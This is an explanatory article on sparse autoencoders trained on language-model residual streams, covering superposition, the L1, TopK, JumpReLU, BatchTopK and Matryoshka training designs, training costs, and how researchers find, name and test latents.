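# Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream: the standard baseline for finding features in language models

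## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it is trained on the residual stream

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector from inside the language model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, which may have millions of entries. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as French text, court citations or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the sum roughly describes what the language model is representing at that point. The SAE learns the list from its training data alone, without human labels. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

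### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can include information from earlier words about whether the text concerns rivers or money. The MLP then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a larger number of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and projects the result back to the original size. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

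Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After layer 3, for instance, the residual stream for a given token is

embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + attention₃ + MLP₃

where every term is a vector of the same length. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The length of the vector is fixed for a given model, at some hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

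### The trouble with single neurons

The simplest way to interpret such a model would be to note what makes each neuron fire. This works for some neurons, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in the researchers' own small language model fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An accurate label for the second neuron would have to list all four, and when it fires, it is hard to tell which of them the text contained.

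Individual coordinates of the residual stream look even less promising than neurons. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets the neurons apart from other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Nothing comparable acts on the residual stream. If we rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically with entirely different coordinates, so a single coordinate should have no particular meaning.

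Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the coordinates do have some special status in practice, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. But Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested the coordinates in small open models and found them no more interpretable than random directions.

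### Features as overlapping directions

If the unit of meaning isn't the coordinate, the usual proposal is that it is a direction. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own fixed direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these directions:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here x is the activation, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is the strength of that feature on this token. Most of the aⱼ are zero because most features are irrelevant to any given token. For example, a token in an English tenancy contract has nothing to do with Korean or cats. The best-known evidence that features are directions predates transformers. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue from the architecture. A typical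 layer begins with a linear map, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction, while most other ways of representing the feature would take several steps.

It is still unclear whether the hypothesis holds for all concepts (the strong version) or only some (the weak version). In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for the weak version and a good deal of evidence against the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

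The equation does not specify how many features there are. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model could plausibly use far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra features along directions that overlap slightly. There is room for many such directions because the number that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with d.

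Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent from four inputs in five, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

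Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its neighbour is about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. Readings along the two more distant directions are about −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. A small threshold can remove the 0.31 as well, but it also shrinks the true values. The arrangement fails when several features are active together, but if each is present on a tenth of inputs and they occur independently, a given pair is active together on only one input in a hundred. The nonlinear step matters as much as the sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case of two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

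Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when there are more feature directions than axes, a single coordinate can cut across several meaningful directions. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because, as Shi and colleagues note, features at right angles to each other also produce them if rotated away from the axes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition the widely accepted explanation but also cites work that traces some polysemanticity to sparse regularisation or noise.

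In an example from Bricken and colleagues, ordinary language-model training favours a neuron that fires for two features over one that fires for a single feature, even without superposition. The example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the right token whenever that feature occurs and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

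Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and some recent work disputes that their neurons are as hard to interpret as people usually assume. SAEs don't depend on the hypothesis being true. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so finding such directions is only weak evidence for it.

### From dictionary learning to the autoencoder

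Suppose the equation holds. A researcher can collect x for as many tokens as she likes, but she doesn't know the directions or the strengths. Dictionary learning is the attempt to recover both from the activations alone, assuming that few strengths are nonzero at a time. This assumption is needed because infinitely many weighted sums can produce the same x when there are more directions than dimensions. It narrows the choice to sums with few terms. The exact form of this search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

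An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through two layers. The first layer, the encoder, has one hidden unit, or latent, for each entry in the list. For each latent, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The second layer, the decoder, stores one vector per latent, called its decoder direction. It multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then adds the results and a fixed offset to produce a reconstruction of x. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. Training pushes the reconstruction towards x while holding down the number of active latents. In the largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), fewer than 300 of about 34 million latents were active on an average token.

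Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning algorithms before choosing the SAE, a weaker method, for two reasons. First, an SAE can be trained on very large datasets; theirs was trained on 8 billion activations. Second, they worried that the classical methods were too strong and might find structure that the language model itself can't extract. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so the model's own layers can probably extract whatever the SAE can, though the resemblance doesn't prove that they do.

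A method that starts from the activations needs no labels, so researchers don't have to guess which categories the network uses. Templeton and colleagues recount a case where such a guess was wrong. Researchers trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and looked for a linear representation of each square as "black" or "white", but did not find one. Other researchers then found that the network did represent the board linearly, but as pieces belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

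Most SAE papers call the latents "features", which implies that they match something the language model represents. That needs evidence, because a latent is a part of the SAE and exists whether or not it matches anything in the model. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Where the method came from

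Sparse coding began with images. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of elements that could be combined, a few at a time, to build natural images. The elements they found resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Templeton and colleagues note that neurons, which were the sparse factors explaining the data in that work, are the data to be explained in a language model.

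Others applied the idea to word embeddings, and Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) applied it to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They treated the vector for a word in context as a sparse sum of "transformer factors" and learned one dictionary for the outputs of all layers. That dictionary had fewer directions than the stream has dimensions, so it could not have listed every feature if, as superposition predicts, there are more features than dimensions. In a 2022 interim report, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used an SAE to find more directions than the stream has dimensions in a one-layer transformer.

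Two papers made the approach popular in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models whose streams are 512 and 1,024 numbers long. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. The same group at Anthropic switched to the residual stream in 2024, when it moved to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

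### The case for the residual stream, and the costs

The main reason to train on the residual stream is coverage. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream, so anything the model has worked out by layer 12 and will use later must be in the streams at layer 12. An MLP's neurons hold only what that MLP is computing.

An SAE on the residual stream also takes less compute, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. An SAE on the stream therefore needs about a quarter of the weights for the same number of latents, or about a sixteenth at the same expansion factor (latents per dimension). Templeton and colleagues cite this advantage, and they chose the middle layer because they expected the more abstract features there. Cunningham and colleagues found that their training recipe worked best on the residual stream. On MLP activations, many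 latents never fired, and in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret.

A subtler reason to use the residual stream is that several layers may produce a feature together. Training puts little pressure on a model to compute something in layer 17 rather than layer 18, so the model may spread the work over both, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on either layer's MLP would capture only part of the feature, but the residual stream after both layers contains the sum of their contributions. Templeton and colleagues note that this is only a partial solution, because at any given layer the contributions of later layers are still missing.

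Because the residual stream sums the outputs of many components, an active latent in a residual-stream SAE shows that something is present at one layer and one token, but not which component put it there. The attention head or MLP responsible may be ten layers earlier. The latent also doesn't show that later layers use the information, since information stays in the stream until something removes it. And an SAE processes one token's vector at a time, so it can't show which earlier token the information came from. SAEs trained on successive layers also tend to find the same features again. Cunningham and colleagues found many latents in different layers that matched similar properties of the text and pointed in similar directions.

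In 2021, Elhage and colleagues expected the residual stream to be unusually hard to interpret because it is a bottleneck, and they preferred to trace the connections between pairs of layers. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLPs have already written to the stream, and together they have 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Dictionary learning is meant to handle this kind of crowding, which partly explains why researchers returned to the stream once SAEs were available. To study which component computed what, they have since built relatives of the SAE, such as transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

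## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE is trained on the activations of an already trained language model. The language model's weights stay frozen, and only the SAE's encoder and decoder change.

### Collecting the activations

The researcher runs a large amount of text through the language model and saves the residual-stream vector at one layer for every token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models this way, using text similar to the data Google had trained its models on and skipping the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends. Activations at the first position can be outliers. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that in most layers of GPT-2 small they were more than ten times as long as activations elsewhere, so a few of them could dominate an average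 of squared errors.

Neighbouring tokens tend to be about the same subject, so researchers shuffle the activations before training. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them in buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not be much better, but did not check.

The last step before training is to normalise the activations. Lieberum and colleagues divided every activation by one fixed number, chosen so that the mean squared length was 1. Without this step, each layer would need its own training settings, because raw lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers. After training, they folded the number into the SAE's weights so that users could feed in raw activations.

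### The equations and the loss

For an activation x and an SAE with m latents, the encoder and decoder are

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of m latent values and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, and column j of W_dec is the decoder direction dⱼ. The function f, a ReLU in the original design, keeps z sparse. Many implementations subtract b_dec from x before encoding. This doesn't change what the SAE can compute, because b_enc can absorb the subtraction.

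The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. But training works by gradients: it nudges each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss. Lowering a latent's value from 2.0 to 1.9 leaves the count of active latents unchanged, so the count gives no gradient. The original SAEs therefore penalise the sum of the latent values, called the L1 norm:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

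The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. A larger penalty weight λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

This loss can be lowered without making the SAE any sparser. Halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's share of the penalty. Repeating this for every latent would drive the penalty toward zero. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, and Lieberum and colleagues likewise rescaled the directions after every update. A later alternative multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction in the penalty, so that the rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

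Training begins with random decoder directions, and the encoder usually starts as a copy of them. The SAE then processes the activations in batches, often of about 4,000, and its weights are updated after each batch. Lieberum and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero over the first 10,000 updates.

### A worked example

Take an activation with two numbers, x = (2.0, 1.5), and a dictionary of three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6). Leave out the offset b_dec. There are two simple ways to write x exactly:

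2.0 d₁ + 1.5 d₂ = (2.0, 1.5), at an L1 cost of 3.5

2.5 d₃ = (2.0, 1.5), at an L1 cost of 2.5

The penalty favours the second, which uses one latent instead of two. The designers of the loss intended this, but it may not match what the language model does. Suppose d₁ stood for French and d₂ for legal text, and the model stored them separately. If French legal text were common in the training data, the loss would still favour a single latent for the combination. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note that SAEs form such spurious combinations in toy models, and list whether this also happens in real models as an open problem.

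The exact reconstruction doesn't minimise the loss, however. If λ = 1 and the third latent has value z, the squared error is (2.5 − z)² and the loss is

(2.5 − z)² + z

The loss is 2.5 at z = 2.5. It is lowest at z = 2.0, where the squared error is 0.25 and the total is 2.25. The reconstruction is then (1.6, 1.2), which has the right direction but is a fifth too short. If the SAE used d₁ and d₂ instead, their best values would be 1.5 and 1.0 and the loss would be 3.0, so the loss is still lowest with d₃ alone.

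Researchers call this effect shrinkage. For a single active latent whose true value is a, the best value under the penalty is a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a true value of 5 becomes 4.5, 1 becomes 0.5, and 0.4 becomes zero. A smaller λ reduces the error but lets more latents become active.

The example also shows why the encoder needs its own weights. If it used the decoder directions as weights, the three latents would have activations of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5, and the reconstruction would be (4.0, 3.0), twice the original. The encoder has to cancel the overlap between the decoder directions. For example, encoder weights of (1, −4/3) for the first latent give 0 on (2.0, 1.5) but still give 2.0 on (2.0, 0), where d₁ is the best description.

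One encoder pass computes a single weighted sum for each latent and applies a fixed function to it. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't always give the correct probability that a latent is active if the latent's direction partly overlaps another's, because the evidence for one latent depends on how much of the activation the others already explain. The proof assumes that activations are built from a known dictionary plus noise.

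### How much shrinkage matters in practice

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They froze the decoder and the set of active latents for each token, then searched for the latent values that gave the smallest reconstruction error. In SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, these values were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage.

Scaling the values back up after training with the L1 penalty helps, but not enough. In Gao and colleagues' test, ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than SAEs trained without the penalty, even with the best possible values. A likely reason, according to Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, is that the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns, and rescaling the values cannot correct those directions.

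### Dead latents

The other common failure is that many latents stop firing. A ReLU has zero gradient wherever its input is negative, so if a latent's input is negative on every token, training never changes its weights and the latent stays off. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Dead latents take up memory and computation but contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

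Dead latents become more common as SAEs get wider. Of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no steps to prevent it.

The first remedy was resampling, in which the researcher pauses every so often and gives the dead latents new starting weights. Gao and colleagues replaced it with two measures. They started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones have missed. If e = x − x̂ is the error left by the main reconstruction, the 512 dead latents with the highest readings produce their own reconstruction ê of that error, and the loss gains the term

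(1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

This gives dead latents a gradient again and increases computation by about 10%. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4.

Researchers still use this auxiliary loss. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders that span several layers. But the loss doesn't always prevent dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, finds that some modern designs have more dead latents when L0 is low, even with the auxiliary loss. Most of these latents fire occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. According to the paper, this suggests that training has converged to a poor solution.

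### Separating whether from how much

In the original design, a single number determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. The L1 penalty is useful for determining whether a latent is active, but it makes the estimate of the latent's strength worse. The designs that followed in 2024 determine activity and strength separately.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues' Gated SAE does this with two encoders:

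gate = 1 if W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0

z = gate × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The gate turns each latent on or off separately, and the second encoder sets its value. W_mag is a copy of W_gate with each row multiplied by a learned number, which reduces the number of weights to learn.

The gate in a Gated SAE jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no useful gradient, which means the loss needs extra terms. An L1 penalty applies to the positive values inside the gate, where shrinkage does little harm. A second reconstruction, made from those same values with a frozen copy of the decoder, trains the gate to open for latents that improve the reconstruction. Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the computation of each training step, so the researchers compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones that had 50% more latents. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAEs needed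 about half as many active latents to reconstruct activations about as well.

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE, based on an older design by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

The loss is the squared error plus the auxiliary term for dead latents. In the worked example with k = 1, an encoder that used the decoder directions would output 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5. TopK would keep only 2.5, and the reconstruction would be exact. In Gao and colleagues' refinement test, TopK values showed no bias towards zero.

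TopK also lets the researcher choose L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, she has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and measure the L0 of each. The drawback of TopK is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, regardless of how many features the activation contains. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, suspected that their activations contain more features, and considered the fixed k probably suboptimal. A TopK SAE also adapts to the k used in training, so raising k well above that value later makes reconstruction worse. Adding a second loss term at 4k during training fixes this but makes the SAE slightly worse at k.

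### JumpReLU and its threshold

In the pentagon example from the previous section, an active feature caused a false reading of 0.31 along its neighbour. An SAE with a ReLU can remove it by lowering the latent's bias by 0.31, but then a true reading of 1 becomes 0.69. The JumpReLU design avoids this by giving each latent a threshold θ. It sets readings below θ to zero and leaves those above it alone:

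z = r if r > θ, otherwise 0

where r is the latent's reading, its entry in W_enc x + b_enc. With θ = 0.4, the false 0.31 becomes 0 and the true 1 stays 1. A Gated SAE that shares its weights in the way described above turns out to be mathematically equivalent to this, and the JumpReLU version is simpler to train.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents itself:

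loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

In the worked example with λ = 1, the third latent now adds 1 to the penalty whether its value is 2.0 or 2.5, so shrinking it from 2.5 to 2.0 doesn't lower the penalty.

The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in θ affects a token only if its reading crosses the threshold, so the gradient on almost any single token is zero. The average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, because raising θ switches the latent off on a few more of them. Each of those switches lowers the penalty by λ and changes the reconstruction error. The researchers estimate the net effect from tokens whose readings fall in a narrow window around θ. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few tokens fall in it, and biased if the window is too wide.

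On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. They also take less compute to train, since they need neither the second decoder pass of Gated SAEs nor the sorting of TopK SAEs. But both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over a tenth of all tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. An SAE with 131,072 latents had fewer than 80 such latents. With JumpReLU, as with the L1 penalty, researchers can reach a given L0 only by trial and error.

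McDougall and colleagues dealt with both drawbacks in 2025. They replaced the penalty with one proportional to the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, and added a second penalty on latents that fire too often. A strong version of the second penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, changed TopK so that k sets the average number of latents per token instead of a fixed number for every token. For a batch of n tokens, they keep the n × k largest readings, so one token may use many latents and another only a few. Their SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Tokens that mark the start of a text, whose activations contain little information, used few.

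This rule would be awkward after training, because a token's latents would depend on the other tokens in its batch. So during training the researchers record the smallest surviving value in each batch and average it over many batches. The finished SAE is in effect a JumpReLU SAE that uses this average as a fixed threshold for every latent.

BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU throughout on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction error was lower than JumpReLU's at every k, but its substitution loss (the rise in the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations) was lower only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret the latents, and assumed they would be about as interpretable as TopK's.

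### Matryoshka training

The Matryoshka SAE changes what the latents have to do, whereas the designs above change how the SAE picks its active latents. It is meant to address a problem in wide dictionaries, where general latents tend to break up into specific ones. A narrow SAE might have one latent for French, while a wide one might have separate latents for French recipes, French news and French contracts, and none for French as a whole. The sparsity constraint encourages this because, as the worked example showed, using one latent for a combination is sparser than using two for its parts.

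*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The researcher picks increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, and the SAE has to reconstruct x from its first m₁ latents alone, from its first m₂ alone, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖² + auxiliary loss

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents. A small dictionary can't afford a direction for every combination, so the early latents do best by covering general properties. The later ones fill in the details. *Position* (2025), a paper on how consistent SAEs are between training runs, notes that a user can also save computation by running only an inner dictionary when it is good enough for the task.

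Matryoshka training doesn't specify an activation rule, so researchers can combine it with any of them. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), for example, uses it with BatchTopK and the auxiliary loss. However, *SynthSAEBench* found more dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs than in plain BatchTopK ones at low L0, though an auxiliary loss adapted to the nested dictionaries reduced the number. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones appear in every training run.

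### What researchers use now

The main designs in 2025 and 2026 are JumpReLU and BatchTopK, each with or without Matryoshka training. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU with Matryoshka training for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, citing its slight advantage in earlier comparisons. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, including those of its new design. Vafaii and colleagues (October 2026) used BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK and JumpReLU as baselines for a new method.

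Plain TopK is still used as a simple baseline, for instance in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026). The original ReLU design with its L1 penalty is now used mostly for comparison, and the Gated design appears mainly in lists of earlier work.

In 2025, McDougall and colleagues, who include several inventors of the Gated and JumpReLU designs, wrote that they were less excited about new SAE architectures than about using SAEs on real problems.

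McDougall and colleagues also adjusted the training objective for a few of their SAEs. Squared error counts errors in every part of the activation equally, even if some parts have no effect on later layers. After ordinary training, they put the SAEs' reconstructions back into the language model and briefly trained the SAEs further, with an added loss term that penalized changes in the model's predictions. This was meant to make the latents capture what affects the output, including small parts of the activation.

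### What training costs

Gemma 2 2B is a small open model with a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. At an expansion factor of 32, an SAE for it has 32 × 2,304 = 73,728 latents. The encoder and the decoder each need 2,304 weights per latent, so the total is

2 × 2,304 × 73,728 ≈ 340 million weights

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs of this size on 500 million tokens. Each run took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, so a university group could do this. But each SAE covers only one layer at one level of sparsity. SAEs for all 26 of the model's layers would have 8.8 billion weights in total, over three times as many as the language model.

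The computation needed to train an SAE grows quickly with the size of the language model, because both the dimension of the residual stream and the width of the SAE tend to grow. At the same expansion factor, Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Llama 3 8B had 131,072 latents and about 1.1 billion weights. Wider SAEs also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 small and 0.65 on GPT-4. Making an SAE ten times as wide takes four or more times as many tokens, and each token requires about ten times as much computation, so the total computation rises about fortyfold.

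Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens and had to split it 512 ways across their hardware. Only a few latents are active on each token, so they skipped the inactive ones in most of the decoder and gradient calculations, which in theory cuts the computation by up to a factor of six. The encoder's forward pass can't skip any latents because it has to compute every latent's value to find out which are large.

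For large projects, storage is a serious expense too. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes of disk, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was still usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them with the language model. In total, they used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

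Some methods reduce training time or the number of learned values. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs already trained on the base model, using conversations, which was faster than training new ones from scratch. Mendoza-Smith restricts each decoder direction to a few nonzero entries. With seven per direction on Qwen2.5-3B, the decoder had 1/293 as many learned values and kept 84% of the standard SAE's score on a measure based on substitution loss.

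Vafaii and colleagues drop the encoder and find each token's latent values by repeated refinement. At a width of 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, their method matched Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs at picking out known concepts with single latents, using about 6 million training tokens instead of 8 billion. Computation falls by less than the token count does, because each token takes many steps instead of one pass.

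### Choosing the layer, width and L0

Before any of this, the researcher has to pick a layer, a width and an L0. The loss doesn't settle any of the three.

Most people train the SAE on a layer between the middle and about five-sixths of the way through the model. By then the activations contain a good deal of information about the text but haven't yet narrowed to predicting the next token. Gao and colleagues used a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and layer 8 of the 12 in GPT-2 small, after early results from the last layer looked worse. They found that the best layer depends on the purpose, because latents in earlier layers were easier to explain by patterns of tokens, while later layers did better at recovering concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. Groups with enough computing power can train SAEs on every layer, as McDougall and colleagues did, though they trained a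 wider range of sizes only on four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

The choice of width depends partly on available compute. Expansion factors of 16 to 64 are typical, and McDougall and colleagues' SAEs ranged from about 16,000 latents to a million. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better and contain more specific latents, and larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error. But nobody knows how many features a model has, so there is no correct width to aim for. Lower error at a greater width also doesn't prove that the dictionary is better. An infinitely wide SAE would be useless even though, as Gao and colleagues point out, it could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single latent each, by having a direction for every possible activation.

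L0 can also be too high. As it approaches the dimension of the residual stream, the SAE can reconstruct activations well from directions that are almost always active, without finding anything sparse. On GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues saw signs of this at k = 256, and at k = 512 the latents were noticeably harder to interpret. Most researchers use much lower values. Bussmann and colleagues used 16 to 64, He and colleagues 80 and 160, and Korznikov and colleagues 80 to 320. Within this range, the choice of L0 still affects which directions the SAE learns, and researchers commonly train several SAEs at different values and compare them. Both Lieberum and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues caution that the field has no agreed measure of which SAE is best.

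## How features are found, named and tested

Training produces a dictionary of numbered but unnamed latents. To claim that latent 31,164,353 is a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher has to pick it out of millions, describe what it responds to, and check the description on new text. The researcher then has to change the latent's value and see whether the language model's output changes as expected from the description. This last test is needed because a latent can have almost no effect on the output even when the description of what it responds to holds up in every check.

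### Finding a candidate

One way to find latents is to browse. Researchers run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, and save the passages on which each latent was most active. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows such passages for many open SAEs. A researcher who finds an interesting latent can then look at its neighbours, the latents whose decoder directions are most similar to its own. Browsing can turn up things nobody thought to look for, but an SAE can have millions of latents, too many for anyone to read through.

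The other way is to start from a prompt. The researcher feeds in text about the concept and lists the latents most active on the relevant token. These often respond to punctuation, syntax or a particular word, so Templeton and colleagues also used sets of prompts. They kept latents that were active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on similar prompts without it. They filtered latents for images in the same way, because some are active on almost any picture. After they removed the latents also active on a photo of Taylor Swift, the top latent for a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge was the bridge latent. To find a latent for insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to latent values on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs.

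The control prompts in a contrast should differ from the other prompts only in the concept being studied. If the prompts about lying are all dialogue and the controls are all news reports, latents for dialogue will rank highly.

A search for a concept's latent can fail. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Common concepts usually had their own latent and rare ones usually didn't. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The language model may still have a concept that lacks its own latent, because broader latents can specify it together. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to pick out New York City.

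### Naming it

Researchers usually name a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI found that descriptions based only on these passages were too narrow, and that descriptions based on samples from the latent's whole activation range did better on new text.

The next step is to test the name on inputs that could show it is wrong. Templeton and colleagues noticed a latent that was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. But it was active on division by zero and invalid function inputs, so they concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code.

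Researchers can also look at which output tokens a latent promotes. In its last step, a language model compares the residual stream with one vector per token, u_t, to give each token a score called a logit. Leaving aside a final normalisation, the direct effect of latent j on token t, per unit of the latent's value, is

u_t · d_j

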